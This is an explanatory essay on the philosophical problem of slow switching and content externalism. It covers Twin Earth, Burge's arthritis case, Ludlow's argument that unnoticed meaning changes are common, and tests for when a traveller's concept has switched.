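# How common slow switching is, for travelling humans and for continually trained models

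## What is slow switching, and why does its frequency matter?

Slow switching is a gradual, unnoticed change in what a person's concepts are about, after a change in their physical or linguistic surroundings. The idea comes from a thought experiment of the late 1980s, in which someone carries a sleeping man to another planet that looks exactly like home. The story interested philosophers because it seems to create a conflict between two attractive views, that the contents of our thoughts depend partly on the world around us and that we can know what we are thinking without investigating that world. Many have dismissed the story as science fiction with no bearing on anyone's actual knowledge, but Peter Ludlow has argued since the mid-1990s that ordinary speakers go through such switches routinely. A similar question about frequency now arises for language models, which their makers retrain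 and replace while people are using them.

### Content externalism

The first of the two views is content externalism, which holds that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's physical and social surroundings. Two people could then be alike in every internal respect and still think different thoughts. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that resembles ours down to the English its inhabitants speak. The one relevant difference is the liquid in its lakes and oceans, which tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a long and complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ.

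Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, fifty years before scientists on either planet could tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth and his exact counterpart lives on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and interior monologue, and whatever Oscar believes about water, his twin believes about the stuff he calls "water". Yet Oscar's word applies to H2O and his twin's applies to XYZ. If a word's meaning determines what it applies to, the two words differ in meaning, and nothing in the speakers' heads accounts for the difference.

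Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon noted that this point about words extends to thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, his thought is about H2O; his twin, using the same words, thinks something about XYZ. The twin has what philosophers call a twin concept, one that seems the same to its owner but is about something different.

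Putnam also gave an everyday example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still applied to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. The individual's part in it is deference, which means letting other speakers, often experts, settle what one's own word applies to.

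In the famous case from Burge's (1979) *Individualism and the mental*, what a patient thinks depends on how the people he defers to use a word. He has many true beliefs about his arthritis (he has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles) and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then asks us to imagine the same man, with the same bodily history and hearing the same words at the same times, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. Burge interprets this second situation as one in which the man has no thoughts about arthritis, since no word he knows means arthritis. He thinks about a broader class of ailments, which later writers call "tharthritis", only because his neighbours use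 the word differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a similar example about furniture. Twin Oscar's community counts broad, overstuffed armchairs as "sofas", so his thought that sofas are delightful applies to some armchairs, while Oscar's does not.

The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerated only slightly when she told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." The Stanford entry lists a dozen dissenters, including John Searle and Noam Chomsky, as well as philosophers who accept externalism for one kind of content but posit a second, "narrow" kind that surroundings do not affect. For someone who rejects externalism outright, a change of surroundings cannot by itself change what a thought is about, so slow switching never happens. The whole dispute therefore depends on externalism being at least roughly true.

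### Oscar's move

Suppose a secret government operative moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and Oscar never notices. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O, so he is wrong when he points at a glass of XYZ and says "That's water". But he stays, drinking XYZ and talking about it with people who have only ever used "water" for XYZ. According to Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, after several years Oscar has acquired the concept that fits his new environment, and "That's water" is now true when he says it of XYZ.

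No one has put a firm figure on how long this takes. Externalists usually hold that moving to another planet overnight does not change content, so the switch has to be slow. They also disagree about whether Oscar loses his old concept (the replacement account) or keeps it alongside the new one (the addition account). Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, mostly assumes replacement for simplicity. Gibbons prefers addition, because contact with a new substance can explain how someone gains a concept but does not obviously explain how he would lose one.

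Either way, the story seems to threaten armchair self-knowledge, which is knowing what one is thinking without investigating the outside world. Oscar's thoughts about XYZ feel to him exactly as his thoughts about H2O did, so he cannot tell by introspection which he is having. He would need to learn facts about the outside world, namely where he has been living and for how long. The rest of us have no better inner evidence than Oscar has. Bar-On, in *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, compares the resulting scepticism with the familiar kind. A person looking at a glass may not know that there is water in it, because she may not be able to rule out an illusion. Surely she still knows that she is thinking there is, but the switching story casts doubt on this too.

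### A judgement that makes itself true

Burge, though an externalist, thought the threat was illusory. In a 1988 paper he granted that Oscar cannot tell a water thought from a twin-water thought by introspection, but denied that Oscar therefore fails to know what he is thinking. When Oscar judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", he must be thinking that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgement. The judgement is therefore true whenever he makes it. "Thinking" here means only having the thought in mind, whether or not he believes it.

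The guarantee holds on both planets. Before the switch, Oscar's thought and his report of it are both about H2O; afterwards, both are about XYZ. Because the report contains the thought, they must be about the same substance, even if his surroundings change.

Burge's guarantee is narrow, though. Boghossian points out that "I believe that writing requires concentration" does not make itself true, since one can judge that one believes something without believing it, and the same goes for desires and fears. The guarantee also doesn't cover "I just now thought that writing requires concentration", because the thought came before the judgement about it. Boghossian takes knowledge of this last sort to be the central case of self-knowledge.

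Even where the guarantee holds, Oscar's judgement doesn't let him say whether he is thinking about water or twin water. He lacks comparative knowledge of content, which is knowing that one's thought has this content and not a specified similar one. Burge conceded a version of this: someone who learns that switches have taken place may be unable to say whether yesterday's thought was about water or "twater". According to the Stanford entry, externalists are generally expected to give up comparative knowledge.

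Whether that is a heavy loss depends on what one thinks ordinary knowledge of content involves. Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, holds that a person can know what she is thinking without being able to compare it with alternatives. That sounds reasonable, since people know plenty of things they could not tell from clever imitations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* raises a difficulty. Suppose that anyone who knows something also knows whatever they know follows from it. Then if Oscar knows that he is thinking that water is wet, he also knows that he is not thinking that twin water is wet, which is the comparison he was supposed to be unable to make. Burge's defender has to find Oscar some way to make the comparison, deny that knowledge always extends to known consequences, or admit that a judgement can be guaranteed true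 and still fall short of knowledge.

Boghossian thinks it does fall short, partly because of an argument about memory. He argues that after a switch, Oscar will not know what he thought before it. Since Oscar has by stipulation forgotten nothing, Boghossian concludes that he cannot have known it at the time. Gibbons replies that a person can lose knowledge by losing a concept, just as they can by forgetting.

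### Barns, dimes and relevant alternatives

Another reply to the switching story starts from a general point about knowledge. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) introduced the example of Henry, who is driving through the countryside and identifying a cow, a tractor, a silo and a barn for his son. The barn is in full view and his eyesight is excellent, so most people would say he knows it is a barn. Suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has not yet passed one, and the barn he is looking at is real, but most people would now hesitate to say he knows it is a barn.

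His eyesight and his evidence are the same in both versions, but in the second there is a realistic possibility that he is wrong, and he could not tell if he were. Goldman proposes that a person knows something only if he can distinguish the actual situation from the relevant situations in which it would be false. A relevant alternative is a possibility that a person must be able to rule out in order to know something. Remote possibilities, such as Descartes's demon, do not ordinarily count. Goldman does not settle what makes an alternative relevant, though he observes that people are more apt to treat an alternative as relevant when it is more likely.

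Ted Warfield in 1992, and Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens in 1994, applied this idea to slow switching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they replied that the possibility of a switch is ordinarily like the possibility of a façade in a district that has none. People are not secretly moved between planets, so an ordinary thinker need not rule out a switch. She can know by reflection alone that she is thinking about water, even though she could not detect a switch if one occurred.

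Boghossian anticipated this reply. He grants that a man can know he has a dime in his hand without checking the neighbourhood for counterfeits, and that under normal circumstances the twin possibility is no more relevant than a counterfeit would be. But if Twin Earth exists and someone moves a traveller back and forth without his knowledge, with a long stay each time, the twin possibility becomes relevant. The traveller is then like a man with a dime in a town full of counterfeits, who has to rule them out even if he doesn't know about them.

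Warfield replies that such a case shows only that externalism can be true while someone lacks armchair self-knowledge, and that people who aren't switched keep theirs. This seems correct as a point about whether the two views are compatible. But it makes an ordinary person's knowledge of her own thoughts depend on the empirical assumption that switches are rare where she lives. If Ludlow is right that they are routine (the prevalence claim), Warfield's reply no longer protects her knowledge.

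Not everyone accepts that frequency would make this difference. Gibbons imagines someone who sees a real duck on a pond that also has decoys. If the decoys are lifelike, he does not know that he is seeing a duck, because he would have mistaken a decoy for one. If they are crude, he does know, because he would have recognised a decoy. Gibbons concludes that Oscar is like the man with crude decoys. If Oscar's thought had been about twin water, he would have believed, correctly, that it was about twin water, since the belief takes its content from the thought. Falvey and Owens raise a similar objection to Boghossian. On this view, Oscar would still have armchair self-knowledge however often he was switched.

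The comparison is imperfect. The man at the pond would get the decoy right because he can tell decoys from ducks, whereas Oscar would get his thought right without being able to tell the two thoughts apart. In Goldman's examples, the people who would be right in the alternative case are the ones who can tell it from the actual case. Since this isn't true of Oscar, the frequency of switching threatens his knowledge only if knowledge requires the ability to discriminate.

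### What there is to count

Discussions of how common switching is can confuse three different quantities. The word "billion" is a useful example. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) uses it to argue that moving from one linguistic community to another without noticing is not so far-fetched. In the United States a billion has always been a thousand million, but on the older "long scale", which some English speakers have used, it is a million million.

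This is a difference in meaning between communities, and one could try to count such differences with dictionaries and surveys of usage. One could also count the people who grew up with the long scale and then went to live among users of the short one. Counting completed, unnoticed switches would require finding which of those people had come to mean the smaller number by "billion" without noticing the change.

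The last figure could be far lower than the others. Some movers will notice the discrepancy the first time a government budget looks a thousand times too large. Others will go home before their usage has settled, or will keep deferring to the speakers they grew up with. "Billion" is a good example of a difference in meaning, but it may be a poor candidate for a switch, because many people who use the word can say how many zeros it has and so could notice the difference. Someone who knows "arthritis" only as the name of a painful condition that doctors treat has much less knowledge that could reveal a difference.

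So a long list of words that vary from place to place shows that there are opportunities to switch, and large numbers of travellers show that people have those opportunities, but neither shows how often a concept changes. It also wouldn't be enough to ask whether a given person has ever switched, since Henry loses his knowledge in façade country without having passed a single façade. If the analogy holds, a speaker who has never switched could lose her knowledge because switches are common around her.

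## How did Ludlow argue that ordinary speakers switch routinely?

Ludlow argued in a five-page paper, *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and the Prevalence of Slow Switching* (*Analysis*, 1995), that many people move between groups that use the same words with different meanings, without realising that the meanings differ. He was answering Warfield, who in 1992 had defended armchair self-knowledge on the ground that switches do not normally happen to people, and his examples did not involve another planet.

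### The steps of the argument

The argument takes content externalism for granted and runs roughly as follows.

1. Speakers practise deference, so what a person's word applies to, and what she thinks when she uses it, depends on the community around her.
2. Different communities apply the same word to different things.
3. People move between these communities without noticing the difference.
4. So the contents of their thoughts change without their noticing, and this happens often.
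5. Something that happens often is a relevant alternative even on occasions when it has not happened.
6. So a speaker can know what she is thinking only if she can rule out that she is using a twin concept, and she cannot do this from the armchair.

Hardly anyone would deny that communities use words differently or that people move between them, and the idea of deference comes from Putnam and Burge. Ludlow's inference from a change of company to a change of content is easier to challenge. It requires a speaker to come to mean what the people around her mean by a word, but a person can live for a long time among people who use a word differently without adopting their meaning.

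According to *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, the claim about relevant alternatives extends the threat even to concepts that have never changed. Ludlow compared a speaker with such a concept to someone handling a genuine coin when counterfeits are in general circulation. In *Externalism, internalism, and knowledge of content*, Butler (1997) stated the principle more generally, writing that "circumstances that tend to occur give rise to relevant alternatives" even where they have not occurred, because they easily might have.

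As Butler words it, frequency matters as a sign of how easily a switch could have happened. This helps Ludlow, who had no count of completed switches, because he needs to show only that people like us could easily have undergone one.

### Biff and the salad greens

Ludlow's main example is Biff, who travels between the United States and the United Kingdom. Americans use "chicory" for *Cichorium endivia* and "endive" for *Cichorium intybus*, while Britons use the names the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two plants as seemingly identical to the untrained eye or palate, but the example would work even if they looked quite different, so long as Biff knew too little to say which plant goes with which name, as Putnam did with elms and beeches.

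To fill out the case, suppose that Biff grew up in Ohio and knows chicory only as a bitter salad leaf. His thought that chicory is bitter is about *Cichorium endivia*, because American growers and grocers call that plant chicory and he defers to them. Then he takes a job in London, where he orders chicory in restaurants and hears British friends complain about its price. If anyone asked him exactly what it was, he would tell them to ask a greengrocer. An externalist who says that Oscar's word "water" has come to apply to XYZ should also say that, after enough time in London, Biff's thought that chicory is bitter is about *Cichorium intybus*. Biff hasn't noticed anything odd, since he believes little about either plant and most of it is true of both.

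Because the two names are swapped, "endive" should have changed too. Biff's "chicory" thoughts in London are then about the plant that his "endive" thoughts were about in Ohio. Oscar lost all contact with H2O when he left Earth, but Biff could find both plants in either country. Only the names that people around him use for the plants differ. So the example depends on deference, and an externalist who thought that only physical surroundings mattered would have no reason to say that Biff had switched.

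Butler describes a similar traveller, an American who stays in Britain for an extended period, only partly understands the word "chicory", and assumes that the British use it as she does. He concludes outright that she is a victim of slow switching, because she defers to her language community, which is now a different one. According to *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Ludlow describes such cases more cautiously. The paper itself denies that merely being in England would be enough to cause a switch.

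### What happens to a frequent traveller's memories

If Biff keeps switching back and forth, this also affects his memory. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, discusses a case from the philosopher Anthony Brueckner in which a person loses his concept of chicory in one switch and regains it in another. The person then says he remembers thinking, long ago, that chicory is bitter. He is right about what he thought, but Brueckner denies that he knows it, because a switch is a relevant alternative for him. Kraay doubts that this is even a memory, since the man has the right concept only by luck. Kraay adds that if switches are as common as Ludlow suggests, then on Brueckner's account failures of memory are equally common.

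Ludlow held that a person's surroundings at the time of recollection determine what a memory is about. When Biff sits in London and recalls a salad he ate in Ohio, he recalls it as a salad of what the British call chicory. Ludlow at first maintained that such memories could be perfectly reliable. By 1999, as Kraay reports, he conceded that such a belief about the past is literally false, but he thought it could still be useful. Someone who learned on Earth that it is possible to drown in water will remember on Twin Earth that it is possible to drown in twin water, and will be safer for it. Kraay objects that this means giving up memory altogether when the person no longer has the old concept.

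If Ludlow is right about how often ordinary people switch, they would regularly have the same problem as Oscar, and many of their memories of what they once thought would be wrong. These mistakes might do little practical harm (Biff's dinner will be much the same either way), since a concept that switches unnoticed usually switches to a similar one.

Ludlow developed this account of memory to defend externalism against Boghossian. He used the claim that switching is common to show what externalists have to give up, not simply to refute externalism. Warfield replied in 1997 that externalism and armchair self-knowledge would be compatible in principle even if people switched regularly. Ludlow answered, in effect, that it was troubling enough if externalists could not have such knowledge in the actual world.

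### Switching without leaving home

Few people move between continents for long, and fewer still talk much about chicory, so cases like Biff's alone would only weakly support the claim that switching is common. Ludlow therefore extended the argument to groups within a single country, where switching could be routine.

Ludlow's example is the word "pragmatism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, different circles of philosophers use it for different but superficially similar theses. Suppose a student learns the word in one department as the name of a view about what gives a sentence its meaning, then moves to another where people use it for a view about what makes a belief true. Both groups talk a lot about practical consequences, so she can join in for months without anyone noticing the difference. If she defers to her new colleagues, she may end up with beliefs about a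 different pragmatism from the one she was taught.

Lawyers, cooks and football supporters all use ordinary words in their own ways, and most people belong to several such groups. According to the Stanford entry, Ludlow suggested that opportunities for an unnoticed switch may be as widespread as polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings. Polysemy is very common. For example, a "school" can be a building, the institution that occupies it, or a group of painters.

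Polysemy usually causes no confusion, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Someone who says that the school burned down and then that the school has hired a new head knows, or would realize after a moment's thought, that she has used the word in two ways. She has two concepts and can tell them apart. Ludlow needs words whose different meanings a speaker mistakes for a single meaning, and these must be much rarer than polysemous words in general.

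The prevalence claim also needs cases that are both common and slow. Biff lives in London long enough for a slow change to happen, but few people are like him. Someone who works in an office, sings in a choir and argues about politics online moves between groups several times a day, but she may spend no more than an hour in any of them, and externalists usually deny that content changes so quickly. A student's move to another department would qualify, and so might a change of career or a marriage into a family of farmers. These add up to a fair number of cases over a lifetime, but far fewer than the conversations in which people use a word differently.

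### Butler's cola

Butler also gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on differences in usage. He assumes, and says he believes, that a certain brand of cola has a slightly different composition in Europe and in the United States, and that only an expert could notice the difference. He calls the two drinks E-cola and U-cola. He imagines an average cola drinker who has spent a fair amount of time in both places and doesn't know that the drinks differ. Externalism seems to imply that she has unwittingly developed two concepts, one for each drink.

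Now she has a thought she would express as "colas taste good". Whichever of the two concepts it contains, the other is a relevant alternative. She cannot tell E-cola thoughts from U-cola thoughts, so by Butler's reasoning she does not know what she is thinking. He thought the same argument would work for beers, pizzas, flowers and anything else that comes in superficially similar varieties.

In Biff's case, people on the two sides of the Atlantic talk differently about the same plants, whereas in the cola case they talk the same way about different drinks. The cola case is therefore much closer to Putnam's original story, though the different liquid comes from a bottling plant rather than a distant planet. Biff could discover his mistake by looking in a dictionary or asking a waiter. The cola drinker would need a chemist, because everyone she knows on both continents is as ignorant of the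 difference as she is.

The cola drinker also ends up with two concepts, which fits the addition account of switching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, most discussions, including Ludlow's work on memory, assume that the new concept replaces the old one. Burge favours addition, and Kraay reports that Burge later denied ever meaning that a switch destroys the old concept.

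Whether frequent travellers lose their old concept or keep both affects what they fail to know. If Biff has lost his old concept, he is cut off from some of his past thoughts, but his present thought could contain only one concept of chicory. The cola drinker can use both of her concepts but has only one word for them, so her ignorance concerns her present thought, which armchair self-knowledge is supposed to cover.

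If Butler is right, physical switches could far outnumber social ones, since hardly anything that people eat, drink or grow has exactly the same composition everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even tap water has different substances mixed into it in different towns. But few externalists would accept that a person acquires a new concept of water with almost every change of address, so some differences in composition must be too small to matter. Butler himself pointed out that externalists rarely say how to draw the line, and without it the physical cases can't be counted. The cola may not be a physical case at all, since *Deference and Self-Knowledge* treats the brand name as applying to whatever the company makes, regardless of the recipe.

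This is less of a problem for the salad greens. British and American speakers already distinguish the two plants and name them separately, so no one has to decide whether the difference is large enough to matter.

### Words that change from one conversation to the next

Almost twenty years after the *Analysis* paper, Ludlow published *Living Words* (2014), a general theory of word meaning in which meanings change much faster than they do for Biff. He begins the book by describing how people on aeroplanes ask him how many books he has written. He replies that it depends on what they mean by "book". He has edited volumes of other people's work, published an e-book of about fifty pages, and written a dissertation that a linguistics club issued with minor revisions. Some people count these and others do not, so the answer may be two, three, six or ten.

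Ludlow thinks most words are like this. He argues that speakers build small, temporary languages, which he calls microlanguages, in the course of a conversation. On the traditional picture, a language is instead a fairly stable system that people learn and then use, and its words change slowly and in much the same way for everyone. Ludlow holds that word meanings are dynamic, so they can shift between conversations and even within one. He also holds that they are underdetermined, which means there is never a complete answer to what a word applies to. Speakers can sharpen a meaning when they need to, but never completely, and he applies this view even to "hexagonal".

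Ludlow argues that much of what people say serves to adjust the meanings of words. In an example he takes from the linguist Chris Barker, a speaker who says "Jones is bald" may be proposing that, for this conversation, anyone with as little hair as Jones counts as bald, rather than telling her listeners anything new about Jones. Ludlow denies that "bald" has a core meaning. Some theorists would say that it strictly means not having a single hair and that people use it loosely, but for Ludlow that strict sense, if it exists, is only one of many the word can take. He has continued to work on the idea, and PhilPeople's *Peter Ludlow* lists a 2017 chapter of his on microlanguages, vagueness and paradox.

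This initially seems to strongly support the claim that switching is common. If meanings differ from one conversation to the next, a community can be as small as two people in adjacent seats, and everybody moves between communities all day. Speakers don't always notice, either. In the aeroplane conversation, they explicitly settle what "book" is to mean, but *Living Words* also has a section on "unreflective entrainment", so Ludlow does not suppose that people negotiate every meaning openly.

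Yet these shifts differ considerably from Oscar's. His story makes sense only because "water" definitely applies to one substance at first and to another later. According to Ludlow, what "book" applied to was never fully settled. Suppose a woman uses the word at breakfast, where nobody mentions dissertations, and again at work, where her colleagues count them as books. It is hard to say that her concept has switched from excluding dissertations to including them, since at breakfast the question was open. She also doesn't seem ignorant of what she was thinking at breakfast, because if nothing had settled whether dissertations counted, there was no fact about it for her to miss.

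Ludlow's theory also casts doubt on deference to experts about what words mean. Biff switches because "chicory" has an established meaning in Britain, which greengrocers and botanists know and he does not. This explanation is close to the picture of language as a shared currency that Ludlow rejects in *Living Words*. He says that even legal dictionaries and written laws do not fully settle the meaning of a word like "murder". An expert may still know far more than Biff about salad plants, but if Biff and his friends build their own small language over lunch, it is less obvious that the expert's usage determines what they are talking about.

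Ludlow thinks the meaning of "know" also changes with the conversation. A man can truly say at home that he knows where his car keys are, and then say in an epistemology class that he cannot be sure there are any cars or keys. By the same reasoning, "Biff knows what he is thinking" could be true at a dinner party and false in a seminar on slow switching. So even very frequent switches might threaten people's self-knowledge only by the standards of the seminar.

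*Living Words* supports the claim that people often use the same word differently without noticing, but it does not make slow switching more common, and it makes the idea of a switch hard to apply to many words. The salad greens are less affected than most examples, because a swap between two plants is different from an open question about where a word stops applying. However loosely Americans use "chicory", they do not ordinarily mean the plant they call endive. "Pragmatism" is a less secure example, because philosophers who disagree about it may be arguing over how to sharpen one open-ended word rather than using two words that happen to sound the same. If Ludlow's later theory is right, the best candidates for slow switching are words that two groups apply to clearly different things, and these are far rarer than words like "book".

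## When has a traveller's concept actually switched?

British and American speakers use "sycamore" for clearly different trees. In Britain it is a kind of maple, *Acer pseudoplatanus*, and in the United States it is a kind of plane tree, *Platanus occidentalis*. Suppose Ruth grows up in Leeds with a sycamore behind the house, then moves to Philadelphia, where an American sycamore stands outside her building. Like Biff with his chicory, she knows too little to notice the difference. Both trees are tall and have lobed leaves, and she has never looked closely at either.

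Like Oscar with his first glass of XYZ, Ruth is presumably mistaken when she first points at the tree outside and says "That's a sycamore". Once her concept has switched, the same remark would be true. She won't feel the switch or say anything that reveals it, so no one can count switches without a test for when one has happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost no externalist has discussed at any length how to choose between interpretations of a switch. The existing tests give conflicting results for Ruth, both after one year in Philadelphia and after ten.

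### The main source of her information

One test comes from a theory of proper names that the philosopher Gareth Evans published in 1973. Saul Kripke had argued that a name goes on referring to whatever people first gave it to, as long as each new speaker means to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Evans replied that names sometimes change bearers by accident. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and used it for the island. On Evans's theory, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, even if that information is inaccurate.

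Evans summed up the theory with an example that the University of Washington's *Evans* retells. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his home town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the town's surviving elders mistake him for Turnip. Younger residents pick up the name and keep using it for the hermit after the elders die.

Evans thought that whether the name came to refer to the hermit depended on how much the elders had passed on about the original Turnip. If they said little, nearly everything the younger people associate with the name comes from the hermit, and it becomes his name. If they told plenty of stories, the original man may still be the dominant source of what the younger people associate with the name. The younger people are then mistaken about the hermit, and would admit it if they learned the whole history.

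Evans was writing about names in a community, but we can apply his idea to Ruth. After three days, nearly everything she associates with "sycamore" comes from maples in Leeds. After a year, she has walked past the American tree several hundred times and heard her landlord complain about its roots, so her information is mixed. After ten years, most of it probably comes from American trees, and her concept has switched. If she had spent her childhood drawing the maples in Leeds, the switch might have taken much longer. On this test, the people who know least about a thing switch most easily. This fits Ludlow's view that slow switching is common, since most of us know little about most of the things we have words for.

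The Turnip case itself is less helpful to him. The younger residents, who end up using the name for someone else, never knew the original man. The elders did know him, and Evans says they are simply wrong about who the hermit is. Ruth is more like the elders. A daughter born in Philadelphia would be like the younger residents, but she would have the American concept from the start, so she would never have switched. A word can therefore change its meaning in a family or a town without any one person's concept changing.

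Evans was also vague about what makes a source dominant, as the University of Washington notes point out. Ruth may have hundreds of dull impressions of the American tree and a few vivid ones of the British tree, and it isn't clear how to weigh them.

Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, does not accept that names change bearers. He argues that Marco Polo tried to use "Madagascar" as his informants did, failed, and so started a new name that sounded the same. There were then two names, just as two men called David have different names that sound alike. If words for kinds work similarly, Ruth's old word hasn't changed, and she has unwittingly picked up a second one. She would still believe she was using the word she grew up with, so she would be no better informed about her own thoughts. But there would be one less reason to think she has lost the old meaning.

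### Remembered samples

Heal (1998) starts from Putnam's account of natural-kind words, on which a liquid counts as water if it is the same kind of stuff as certain standard samples. Heal adds that people can use samples as standards only because they remember particular ones and can usually recognise them again. A slow switch would then happen when samples from the new surroundings replaced the old ones as standards.

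It is hard to tell when a traveller's concept has switched because he still remembers examples from before the move. Heal imagines asking someone what he means by "water" two or three days after a switch. He might mention what he bathed in last week, what is in this glass and what he skated on last winter. Some of these would be H2O and others XYZ. On her third day, Ruth would likewise point to the tree outside and mention the one behind her parents' house in Leeds. After a year she could add several more American trees, but even after ten years she would probably still mention the one in Leeds, since people tend to remember the garden they grew up in.

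Heal therefore asks when a switch is complete, and answers that it is "likely never to be completed". She thinks the traveller's memories keep their content and that he has confused two natural kinds, as someone might confuse twins after meeting each separately.

If Heal is right, Ruth has not switched even after ten years. To complete a switch, she would have to forget the tree in Leeds, or at least stop treating it as an example of what she means. Boghossian stipulates that the traveller in his memory argument has forgotten nothing, so on Heal's view it is doubtful that this traveller has switched at all.

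This also makes Ruth's mistake look more ordinary. She wrongly believes that two trees are of the same kind, which is ignorance about trees rather than about her own mind. But it is still unclear which trees she is thinking about when she thinks that sycamores are handsome.

### One concept, two, or no definite answer

Heal shows how hard it can be to interpret even one sentence. Suppose that after years on Twin Earth, Oscar says that water is all he drinks now, though long ago he drank it with gin. An interpreter could start from the first half and take "water" to mean XYZ, the liquid Oscar drinks on Twin Earth. If he is using the word in a single sense, his memory is then false, because the drink he remembers contained H2O. The interpreter could equally start from the second half, where Oscar recalls a drink he had on Earth. "Water" then means H2O throughout, and he is wrong about what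 he drinks now. Heal thinks the better interpretation may depend on the interpreter's purposes.

Both arguments assume that Oscar's word has the same meaning throughout the sentence. That fits the replacement account, on which Ruth, once switched, can think only of the American plane tree, even when she remembers Leeds. On the addition account, she has both concepts and her word is ambiguous, meaning the plane tree when she talks about her street and the maple when she remembers Leeds.

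The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further possibilities. Ruth might have acquired a broader concept that covers both kinds, so that "That's a sycamore" is true of either tree. Kraay reports that the philosopher Sven Bernecker considered this possibility for the period just after a switch. Ruth might also express two concepts at once, or it might be indeterminate which one she expresses, meaning that nothing about her or her surroundings settles whether her word applies to the maples or the planes.

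These accounts give different totals for the same life. Suppose Ruth returns to Leeds after ten years, goes back to Philadelphia for another ten, and then retires to Leeds, staying long enough each time for a switch.

- If each new concept replaces the old one, she has switched four times.
- If she keeps both, she gained one new concept after her first move and has gained none since.
- If her concept broadened to cover both trees, it changed once, and the later moves made no difference.
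- If the content of her concept is indeterminate, there may be no definite number of switches to report.

The gap grows with the number of moves, and Burge's original story involved decades of them.

Ludlow defended replacement by arguing that a traveller's earlier contents must fade because he now belongs to a new network of causal and social relations. He also objected that keeping both concepts would make some apparently good reasoning invalid. His example was someone who falls into twin water and tries to count how often he has thought that water is wet. Ruth might similarly reason that there is a sycamore outside her window and there was one behind her parents' house, so she has lived beside at least two sycamores. Her reasoning seems sound, but on the addition account "sycamore" changes meaning between the premises, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

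Kraay accepts this consequence and replies that externalists can say such arguments only look sound. That seems fair, since ambiguous words often spoil arguments. It is still a drawback, because Ruth cannot discover her mistake by reflection, as a person who mixes up two senses of "bank" usually can.

Kraay also observes that both sides make empirical claims without evidence, Ludlow when he says that old contents fade and Burge when he says that memory normally preserves them. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, similarly complains that the debate has overlooked scientific work on memory. Psychologists could find out how well emigrants remember the trees of their childhood, which would help apply Heal's test. But Ludlow and Burge could agree about everything Ruth recalls and still disagree about which kind of tree her memories are now about.

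### Current surroundings, with exceptions

Goldberg's (2005) *(Nonstandard) lessons of world-switching cases* offers tentative guidelines for interpreting one remark or belief at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, an interpreter should normally relate a traveller's words to his current surroundings, unless he has only just arrived. This default may also fail if his reasons for a belief are good only if the belief is about his old surroundings, or if he means to report a particular event there. Goldberg suggests that either condition is enough to override the default if the traveller would also reject the local interpretation once told about the switch.

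On her third day, Ruth is still talking about maples. After a year the default probably applies, though the guidelines don't specify when someone stops being a new arrival. After ten years, "The sycamore needs pruning" is about the American tree outside. "I fell out of a sycamore when I was eight" is about the British tree, provided that Ruth would say she meant the one in Leeds if she learned of the difference. She may still believe that sycamores make parked cars sticky, because the one in Leeds did that to her father's car. Her reason supports only a belief about British sycamores, so this belief too may be about maples.

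These judgements are plausible, and they fit the addition account better than the replacement account, since Ruth needs both concepts to have all these thoughts. They also make it misleading to ask simply whether she has switched, because the answer depends on the sentence. A count of switches would have to specify which of her thoughts it covered.

Applying the guidelines would also be far easier than weighing the sources of someone's information, because researchers could explain the difference to emigrants and ask which tree they had meant. But once Ruth knows there are two kinds of tree, her answer may show how she has decided to use the word rather than what she meant by it before.

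### Whom she identifies with

The tests so far concern Ruth's experience and surroundings, but Ludlow's argument also relies on linguistic communities. Lassiter (2008), in *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*, denies that these communities have boundaries precise enough to settle what words mean. Across South Asia from Assam to Afghanistan, each village's speech differs slightly from the next village's. Neighbours understand each other, but people from distant parts of the region often don't. No point along the way marks where one community ends and another begins, so it would be hard to say when a traveller had crossed between them.

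A change of meaning raises the same problem. Suppose Burge's patient convinces his wife, then his children, then the whole neighbourhood that he has arthritis in his thigh, and nobody consults a doctor. Lassiter asks how many people must share the mistake before it becomes the correct local use of "arthritis", and thinks any specific answer would be absurd.

He proposes that a word's meaning depends on whom the speaker would defer to about it if she had the appropriate information. These are the people she identifies with and wants to communicate with, whether or not they live nearby, so in a sense each speaker determines who belongs to her linguistic community. She can still be wrong about what her words mean, because she may be wrong about how those people use them.

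Lassiter illustrates this with the history of "bead", which comes from an Old English word for a prayer. People counted their prayers on rosaries, and some learners took the word to mean the little balls on the string. Those learners were mistaken as long as they would have deferred to people who used the word for prayers. In Lassiter's account, their usage became correct only when those who shared the error began to identify with one another as a separate group.

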